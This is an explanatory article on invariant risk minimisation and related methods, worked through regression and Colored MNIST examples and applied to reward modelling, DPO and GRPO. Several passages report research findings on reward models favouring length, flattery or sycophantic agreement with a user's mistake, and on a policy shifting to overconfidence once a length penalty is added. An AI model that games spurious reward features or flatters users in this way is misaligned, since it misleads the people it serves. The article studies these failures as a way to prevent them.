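# Invariance constraints for robust prediction and preference fine-tuning

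## Environments, spurious features and preference training

An invariance constraint is an extra condition on training a machine learning model. It pushes the model to rely on patterns that hold in every available source of data, rather than in only some. Researchers developed these constraints for ordinary prediction tasks like image classification, and have since applied them to preference fine-tuning, the stage at which a language model learns from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In both settings, the problem is that a model fitted closely to its training data will use anything in the data that helps, including accidents of data collection.

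*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example, a hypothetical collection of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert. A classifier can do very well on these pictures by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It correctly labelled a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its top labels for a cow on a beach were about water and seashore and included no animal. They then measured the effect of changing location using camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by warmth or movement. A classifier trained on ten locations misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations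 and 41.04% of images from nine new locations in the same region, with the same species. Cropping every image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate at new locations was still more than twice as high, so scenery probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

Suppose annotators build a preference dataset by comparing pairs of answers and picking the more accurate one. In this dataset, the accurate answers happen to be longer, perhaps because they needed an extra sentence of explanation. A model can then predict the annotators' choices fairly well by counting words, but it goes wrong on answers that are long and inaccurate.

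### Environments, risk and the pooled average

An *environment* is one of several data sources or conditions for the same task, each with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Each camera location is an environment, and in preference data an environment might be one pool of annotators. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts and lay users who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. The experts ask niche questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. Jargon therefore predicts preference among the experts, but among lay users it may predict nothing, or may predict dislike.

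*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. For models that score text, *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two shifts that can occur independently, a change in the prompts and a change in which language models wrote the responses.

A *stable feature* has the same relation to the outcome in every environment considered. For the common loss functions, this means exactly that the expected outcome, given the feature's value, does not depend on the environment. A *spurious feature* predicts the outcome in training, but its relation to the outcome changes between environments.

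Statisticians often call any correlation that is not causal "spurious", which differs from the definition used here. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the correlation between tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon, so changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation is dependable and could be useful. Under the definition used here, the tide is a stable feature. That definition applies only to the environments considered. If every available pool of annotators has the same taste for long answers, length will count as stable until a pool without that taste is found.

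The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

Here $X^e$ is an input from environment $e$, $Y^e$ is its label, $\ell$ is the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the environment's distribution. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the default way to train almost all models, pools the training data and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. When the environments have equal amounts of data, this minimises the plain average of the risks $R^e(f)$.

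Arjovsky and colleagues have a small example that makes the trouble with this visible. The task is to predict $Y$ from two inputs. The input $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Because $X_2$ is $Y$ plus a little noise, it predicts $Y$ far better than the cause does. The table gives the mean squared error of three linear predictors. Its last column is for a new environment in which $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $X_2$ equals $-Y$ plus noise.

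| Predictor | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Risk, $\sigma^2=10$ | Risk, $\sigma^2=20$ | Risk, $X_2$ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| ERM on pooled data | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 73.6 |
| Lowest worst-case training risk | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 75.3 |

Dropping $X_2$ would raise the average training loss from 0.94 to 15, so ERM keeps it. The only evidence against $X_2$ is that its relation to $Y$ differs between the two sources, and pooling the data removes that evidence. More data would not help, because the figures in the table are exact averages over each distribution and have no sampling error.

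Neural networks can also rely on spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled images of handwritten digits as low or high, then flipped the labels at random a quarter of the time, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label on 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training, but only 17.1% in a test environment where colour matched the label 10% of the time, far worse than random guessing.

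### What invariance asks for

The idea of invariance is to find a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. In the example above, the best weight on $X_1$ alone is exactly 1 in both environments. The best weights on the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ are 0.09 and 0.91 in one environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the other. This small difference is the only evidence in the training data that relying on $X_2$ will later make the predictor fail. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the best-known attempt to turn the idea into a training objective.

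In both training environments, the cause-only predictor is more than ten times worse than ERM. ERM is therefore the better choice for someone who expects to deploy the model on data much like the training data.

Invariance differs from worst-case training, which minimises the largest risk among the training environments instead of the average. In the example, the noisier environment always has the highest risk, so worst-case training fits that environment and puts slightly more weight on $X_2$ than ERM does. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this reliance on $X_2$ does not depend on the particular numbers. Under standard regularity conditions, a worst-case solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and using $X_2$ lowers every such average here. Worst-case training, which includes the group-robust methods, protects against new mixtures of the training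 environments but not against the reversal of a relation.

Distribution matching, another related approach, looks for features that have the same distribution in all environments. This can exclude the right feature. The variance of $X_1$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a matching method would reject or distort it, although its relation to $Y$ never changes. Similarly, cattle might be bigger on average in one country than in another, but body shape would still be the right feature to use. Bottou's (2019) keynote on the same work, *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance*, also distinguishes invariance from statistical robustness and adversarial objectives.

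Invariance constraints work only if the environments really differ. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't help identify spurious features. Similarly, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that if two features of a response always occur together, no analysis of the preference data can separate their effects. For example, if every accurate answer that annotators see is long and every inaccurate one is short, we can't tell from their choices whether they wanted accuracy or length.

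### Learning from comparisons

Preference data consist of *comparisons*. Each is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the response they rejected (the loser).

A *reward model* turns such comparisons into scores. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number $r(x,y)$, higher for better responses. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding one linear layer that maps the model's last internal state to that number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

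$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. From here on $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and no longer the noise level of the earlier example. Training minimises the *Bradley–Terry loss*, the average negative logarithm of that probability over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

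$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The difference $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is the *margin*. At a margin of 0, the model gives each response a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2, it gives $y_w$ a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13, while at a margin of −2 the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the margin, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves it unchanged. The absolute level of a reward is therefore arbitrary, which matters for any method that compares rewards between prompts. Since $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is an average over pooled comparisons, reward modelling is ERM, and everything said above about ERM and spurious features applies to it.

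In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers next train the language model, called the *policy*, to earn high reward. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of this training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

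Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty has a known form: it multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

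where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the policy assigns to response $y$, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. $Z(x)$ would be hopelessly expensive to compute, since it sums over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

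The *implicit reward* of a response is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\theta$ denotes the policy's trainable parameters. It is positive when training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model. The DPO margin is the implicit reward of the winner minus that of the loser. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser. The margin is then $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.14$, which gives only 53% confidence. When $\beta$ is small, the policy can therefore move far from the reference model before the loss becomes small.

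The gradient of the loss weights each comparison by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so the pairs that the policy orders wrongly get the largest weights. For a policy that has come to favour length, those are the pairs in which the short answer won. Each of them pushes the policy strongly in the right direction, but the dataset imagined earlier contains few of them.

### Spurious features inside the margin

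Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show where a spurious feature sits in this machinery. They study a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed list of features, up to normalisation. Some features are *core*, meaning that the annotators' preference depends on them, and the rest are spurious. The DPO margin then splits into two parts:

$$\text{margin} = \beta\big(\tilde\theta_c^{\top}\Delta\phi_c + \tilde\theta_s^{\top}\Delta\phi_s\big).$$

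$\Delta\phi_c$ is the difference between winner and loser in the core features (such as accuracy), and $\Delta\phi_s$ is the difference in the spurious ones (such as length). The vectors $\tilde\theta_c$ and $\tilde\theta_s$ are the weights on those features, measured from the reference model. The loss depends only on the sum of the core and spurious terms, so favoring the winner because it is longer reduces the loss as much as favoring it by the same margin because it is more accurate.

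Moya and colleagues identify two ways the spurious weights grow. Winners may be longer than losers on average, so that length predicts the winner directly. Or differences in length may correlate with differences in accuracy and so predict the winner indirectly. Both are properties of the distribution the comparisons come from, so collecting more comparisons from the same distribution does not remove them.

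But neither makes reliance on length inevitable. If annotators' choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula with accuracy as its only input, and the model could measure accuracy perfectly, zero weight on length would minimize the loss, however tightly length and accuracy were correlated. Real models measure length exactly but accuracy badly, so length serves as a proxy for the part of accuracy they miss.

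Real training data contain the imbalances this account depends on. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote responses to exaggerate length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one trait at a time. On average, people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions (the traits correlated at −0.12 with human preferences), while a strong reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36).

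Reward models still have this problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found length-related bias in all five reward models they tested, but its direction varied. An older model favoured padded answers, while several newer ones gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They report that on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, public reward models gave higher average scores to answers that endorsed the mistake than to answers that corrected it. How much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from preference training is less settled. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to measurement, because counting changed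 answers doesn't separate the influence of the user's claim from how strongly the model favoured its original answer.

### Group relative policy optimisation

DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning has the policy write new responses during training and scores them as it goes. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used way of doing this, and it comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses (64 in the original work), and a reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO then standardises the scores within the group:

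$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

$\hat A_i$ is the *advantage* of response $i$, and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one. A cap limits the incentive to move the policy far in any single update, and a KL penalty keeps it near its reference model.

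Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary prompt-level offset in the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward differences, so four responses with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1 get the same advantages (−1, −1, 1 and 1) as four with rewards 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.01. If four answers to a prompt are equally good but the reward model scores the two longer ones slightly higher, standardisation makes the training signal for length as strong as if the difference were large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes a related bias in which the division favours prompts whose answers vary little in correctness.

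Reinforcement learning also differs from the cow photograph example because the policy changes the distribution of responses that its own reward model has to score, whereas training a classifier does not change the camera locations. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report one consequence of this in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token to remove the bias towards longer responses. The responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell, while its multiple-choice scores did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. They conclude that the penalty had moved the optimisation pressure from length to another spurious feature that correlates with it.

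## Invariant risk minimisation: the objective and its practical form

IRM grew out of a statistical method for finding the causes of an outcome. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with a list of candidate variables, an outcome $Y$ and data from several environments. Their method, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), has three steps:

1. Take every subset of the variables, including the empty one, and test whether the distribution of $Y$ given the variables in that subset is the same in every environment.
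2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report the variables that appear in all the remaining subsets.

The test has two versions for linear models. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data, then compares the residuals (prediction errors) in each environment with those in all the others. If their mean or variance differs by more than chance would explain, the subset fails.

One of their examples uses gene-knockout experiments. The first environment contains ordinary measurements of gene activity, and the second contains measurements taken after knocking out some other gene. The activity of gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data, so the empty subset fails. But once they conditioned on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the two environments no longer differed significantly. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

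### Why direct causes pass the test

A *structural equation model* writes each variable as a function of its direct causes plus some noise of its own. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations, for instance by fixing a variable's value or making it noisier. Suppose the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than $Y$, and no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes. Then the equation for $Y$ is the same in every environment, and so is the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes, even if the causes take very different values from one environment to the next.

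An indirect cause of $Y$ can stop predicting $Y$ in a new environment, even when the direct causes predict it as before. For example, rain causes accidents by making roads wet. In a town with covered roads, rain no longer predicts accidents, but wetness predicts them as before. Effects of $Y$ can also become unreliable predictors, because an environment may change how $Y$ produces them.

A small example shows why ICP intersects the subsets that pass rather than picking one. Let $X_1$ have variance $s$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two environments have $s=10$ and $s=20$.

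| Subset | Weights, $s=10$ | Weights, $s=20$ | Residual variance, $s=10$ | Residual variance, $s=20$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 11 | 21 | Fails |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| $X_2$ | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | Fails |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |

The pair passes even though $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, because $X_2$ arises from $Y$ in the same way in both environments. Intersecting the two subsets that pass leaves $X_1$, which is correct. Picking the one with the smallest error would have kept $X_2$.

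*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that, if the environments vary enough, the subsets that pass are exactly those that contain every direct cause of $Y$ and none of $Y$'s descendants (the variables that $Y$ affects, directly or through others). The environments vary enough when they meet two conditions. First, every subset that lacks a direct cause must fail for some pair of environments. Second, every subset that includes a descendant must fail for some pair. The table above meets the first condition but violates the second. Even when both hold, a passing subset still passes after adding an irrelevant variable that $Y$ does not affect, so the direct causes are the smallest invariant set but not the only one.

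For any collection of environments, if the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes with probability at most $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every variable that ICP reports is a direct cause. This is because ICP reports the intersection of the subsets that pass the test, and when the true set is one of them, the intersection can't contain anything outside it. ICP is conservative, so in practice it may find some causes and miss others. With a single environment it reports nothing, because the empty subset satisfies the condition.

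However, the guarantee is only as reliable as the test. In Patel's simulations, two natural designs for a test that does not assume linearity wrongly rejected invariant subsets 49.3% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

The bigger obstacle for machine learning is the search over subsets of variables. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and thirty have about a billion. For images, the search would be pointless even if it were feasible, because no fixed set of pixels represents the cow in every image. A method for images has to construct the right variables as well as select them.

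### The regression example

ICP also requires more than a good predictor needs, as the two-variable example from Arjovsky and colleagues in the first section shows. In that example, $X_1$ has variance $s$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $s$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, again with $s=10$ and $s=20$. Unlike in the table above, the variance of the noise in $Y$ changes between environments.

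Least squares finds the best weights $a$ on $X_1$ and $b$ on $X_2$ by solving two linear equations, whose coefficients are the variances and covariances of the variables:

$$\begin{pmatrix} s & s \\ s & 2s+1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} s \\ 2s \end{pmatrix} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad b = \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

As noted in the first section, these weights change with $s$. This is because $X_1$ and $X_2$ act as two noisy readings of $Y$, with error variances $s$ and 1, and the best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance. As $s$ grows, the reading from $X_1$ gets worse and the weight shifts to $X_2$.

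Regressing on $X_2$ alone gives a weight of $2s/(2s+1)$, which also changes with $s$, from 0.952 to 0.976. Regressing on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of $s/s = 1$ for every value of $s$.

ICP would reject all four subsets here, even $X_1$ alone, because the residual variance given $X_1$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. But the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ is the same in both, which is enough for prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore allow the noise in $Y$ to change, and require only that the *expected value* of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same. Patel notes that this condition is strictly weaker than ICP's.

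### The objective

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A *representation* $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. (The word "classifier" is customary even when the task is regression.) The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

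The left part is the ERM objective with equal weight on each environment. IRM adds the constraint, which requires that retraining the classifier on any single environment, with the representation held fixed, could not improve on $w$ in that environment. The problem is *bi-level*, meaning that each constraint contains its own optimisation problem.

In the regression example, the natural candidates for $\Phi$ compare as follows.

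| Features that $\Phi$ keeps | Best $w$, $s=10$ | Best $w$, $s=20$ | Allowed? | Sum of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.048, 0.952 | No | |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | No | |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | Yes | 30 |
| None (output always 0) | any | any | Yes | 60 |

The last row shows a problem that comes up again later. If the representation discards all information about the input, every classifier performs equally well on it, so the constraint holds trivially. Only the risk term rules this solution out, and here it does so by a wide margin.

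However, IRM can keep a feature that is an effect of $Y$ rather than a cause. In the earlier ICP table, the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ had weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in both environments, so it would also satisfy the IRM constraint. IRM would choose the pair, including the effect $X_2$, because it has half the risk of $X_1$ alone. This is the right choice unless the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ changes after training. IRM removes a feature only when its relationship with $Y$ differs between the training environments, a condition that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) also states when applying the method to text classification.

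### From the objective to IRMv1

Solving the bi-level problem exactly would require refitting a classifier in every environment each time the representation changes, which is impractical for a neural network. IRMv1 replaces the constraint with a penalty that gradient descent can minimise.

The obvious penalty, the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment, can drive gradient descent away from the right answer. Suppose the representation keeps $X_1$ and a scaled copy of the other input, $cX_2$, and fix the classifier at $(1,0)$, which uses only $X_1$. The ideal solution is $c=0$. But when $c$ is small and not zero, the best classifier for an environment offsets the scaling with a very large weight on $cX_2$, so the penalty grows as $c$ approaches 0. For $s=10$ the squared distance is about 1.7 at $c=1$, 83 at $c=0.1$ and more than 8,000 at $c=0.01$, and it drops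 to 0 only at exactly $c=0$.

A better penalty is the squared length of the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$. If $w$ is the best classifier for an environment, this gradient is zero. For the same representation, the squared gradient is $4c^2s^2$, which for $s=10$ is 400 at $c=1$ and 4 at $c=0.1$. The penalty shrinks smoothly to zero as the model approaches the right answer.

The next step removes $w$ from the search. The split between representation and classifier is redundant, because doubling every feature and halving every weight gives the same predictor. So $w$ can stay at any convenient non-zero value while $\Phi$ adapts to it. For linear predictors the convenient value can even be a single number. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for convex, differentiable losses a linear predictor with weight vector $v$ satisfies the IRM constraint, for some choice of representation, exactly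 when

$$v^{\top}\nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

The left side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the predictions grow by the same factor. One direction of the proof is easy, because if the classifier is optimal on its features, no change of weights lowers the risk, including rescaling them all. The other direction uses a representation that discards exactly the directions of the environments' risk gradients. The predictor is orthogonal to those gradients, so the representation preserves it, and no remaining direction can lower any environment's risk. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) restates the result: for linear classifiers on a representation, checking a single scalar multiplier is equivalent to checking a classifier of any dimension.

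In the regression example the condition for a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$s\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0.$$

For one value of $s$, this equation describes an ellipse in the plane of $a$ and $b$, so infinitely many predictors satisfy it. If it must hold for two values of $s$, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracketed term is zero. This forces $b = 0$, so with two environments the only solutions are the causal predictor ($a = 1$) and the predictor that always outputs zero ($a = 0$).

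So the classifier becomes the fixed number 1, and $\Phi$ becomes the entire predictor. The number stays in the formula only so that there is something to differentiate with respect to. The resulting objective, which also applies to other losses and to neural networks, is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between low risk and invariance.

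The ERM solution has weights of about 0.06 and 0.94, where the derivative with respect to the dummy classifier is $+0.59$ when $s=10$ and $-0.59$ when $s=20$. The predictor would improve in the first environment if its outputs were slightly smaller, and in the second if they were slightly larger. The derivatives cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM stops there. Squaring them before adding prevents the cancellation and gives a penalty of 0.34 in each environment.

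Those penalties are small compared with the causal predictor's extra risk. The risks add up to 1.9 for ERM and 30 for the causal predictor, so the causal predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. Large penalty weights are normal for this method.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) describes the penalty as a measure of how much the risk varies with the classifier, in the same sense that image-processing methods measure variation across a picture. This suggests an alternative that uses absolute values where IRMv1 uses squares, and Lai and Wang report competitive results with it. The scalar check has known weaknesses for nonlinear predictors, some of which pass it without being invariant.

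### Estimating the penalty from minibatches

The penalty is the square of an average, and this causes trouble when training uses small random samples, or *minibatches*. Let $g$ be the derivative for a single example and $\bar g$ its average over a minibatch of $n$ examples. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g^{\,2}] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{n}.$$

The first term is the true penalty, and the second is sampling noise, which is always positive. At the causal predictor in the regression example, $g$ has mean 0 and variance $4s^2$. With 100 examples per minibatch, the estimated penalty would average 4 when $s=10$ and 16 when $s=20$, although the true penalty is zero in both cases. A large $\lambda$ would then push the model away from the correct solution.

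Two independent minibatches from the same environment solve the problem. The noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the product of their averages has the right expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar g_1\,\bar g_2] = \mathbb{E}[\bar g_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\bar g_2] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2.$$

An individual product can be negative even though it estimates a square, but the products are correct on average. Small experiments can avoid the issue by using all the data at every step. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) does this for the coloured digits, with 25,000 images per batch.

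### The algorithm

One training step of IRMv1 goes as follows.

1. For each environment, draw two random minibatches.
2. Compute the network's outputs, multiply them by the dummy classifier $w = 1.0$, and compute the mean loss on each minibatch.
3. Differentiate each mean loss with respect to $w$ to get $\bar g_1$ and $\bar g_2$.
4. Average the two losses to estimate the environment's risk, and multiply $\bar g_1$ by $\bar g_2$ to estimate its penalty.
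5. Add up the risks and $\lambda$ times the penalties over all environments.
6. Update the network's parameters by gradient descent on this total, and leave $w$ at 1.0.

The penalty is a derivative, so step 6 differentiates a derivative. Standard software does this automatically, and it adds little computation because $w$ is a single number.

The value of $\lambda$ has to change during training, and the timing of the change matters a great deal. If $\lambda$ is high from the start, the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to output zero for every input. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction of the coloured-digit experiment, reports this as the most common failure. The network settled on a constant output, accuracy stuck at 50% in all environments, and training never recovered. When $\lambda$ was too low, the network behaved as if trained by ERM. Starting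 with no penalty and raising it later worked, although the results still depended on the random seed.

Raising the penalty too late also fails. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which also introduced the related method V-REx, measured how test accuracy on the coloured digits depended on when the penalty was raised. The best time was after roughly 100 passes through the data, when the network had learned useful features but had not yet begun to memorise individual training images. A network that has memorised its training set has almost no loss in any training environment, so its gradients are tiny and the penalty is close to zero whatever features it uses. Plain ERM therefore drives the IRMv1 penalty down on its own if run for long enough.

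This suggests raising $\lambda$ when accuracy on held-out images from the training environments starts to fall behind accuracy on the training images, which requires no test data. The evidence for this rule comes from the same coloured digits that inspired it, so it is more a hypothesis than an established method.

In practice, people search over schedules. One public version of the coloured-digit code keeps $\lambda$ at 1 for the first 190 of 501 steps, then raises it to about 190,000. From then on, it divides the whole objective by $\lambda$ to keep the gradients in a reasonable range. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* uses ERM for 400 of 600 steps and tries penalty weights from 50 to 5,000. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) searches over ERM phases of 0 to 250 epochs and weights from 10 to 100,000, and finds that resetting the optimiser after the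 ERM phase helps. It is hard to know where to start on a new dataset because reasonable settings for one small dataset span four orders of magnitude.

### How many environments are enough

A predictor that is invariant across the training environments could still fail in a new one. For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem that gives conditions under which this can't happen. The theorem assumes that the outcome is a linear function of hidden causal variables plus noise independent of them. The model's input is a linear mixture of these variables and others that may be correlated with the noise. It doesn't assume Gaussian data or any particular type of intervention.

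Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions and $r$ the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent directions it keeps. If the number of training environments exceeds

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

and the environments are in *linear general position*, then a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. With ten inputs, a representation of rank 1 needs 20 environments, one of rank 5 needs eight, and one of rank 9 needs three. Keeping more of the input makes the requirement easier to meet.

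General position means, roughly, that no environment is redundant given the others. If a predictor's classifier is optimal on its features in every environment, the gradients of the environments' risks at that predictor must all lie among the $d-r$ directions that the representation discards. Under general position, the gradients at any predictor other than the causal one span more than $d-r$ dimensions, so a predictor whose classifier is optimal in every environment must be the causal one.

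Given enough environments, almost every set of input covariances satisfies this condition (the exceptions have measure zero), but structured environments can be among the exceptions. The regression example never meets the condition, however many values of $s$ we add, because the combination $2X_1 - X_2$ is uncorrelated with $Y$ in every environment. A representation that keeps only this combination has the same optimal classifier, zero, in every training environment, but this would change if the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ reversed. IRM still finds the causal predictor in this example with two environments, because a predictor that always outputs zero has a high risk. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient, but probably stricter than necessary.

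The experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues also support this. They extended the regression example to ten causes and ten effects, sometimes with hidden common causes and sometimes with the inputs scrambled together, and trained on three environments. For 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, the theorem would require 13 environments. IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight set-ups, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP was conservative, as its guarantee implies, and rejected most variables. This kept its errors small on the effects but made them large on the causes. When *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reran these experiments, IRM's mean squared error on the weights was at most 0.006 in the set-ups where only the noise in the effects varied.

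No such theorem exists for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each environment's constraint removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, as in the linear case, but they could not find a suitable version of general position to prove it. In a 2022 note on the original work, they wrote that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", and that it was too early to give up.

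### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM on a neural network is Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task from the first section. Its images come from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, with 25% of labels then flipped at random. The colour disagrees with the resulting label on 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test. Because the colour is based on the label after flipping, it carries information about the label that the digit's shape lacks.

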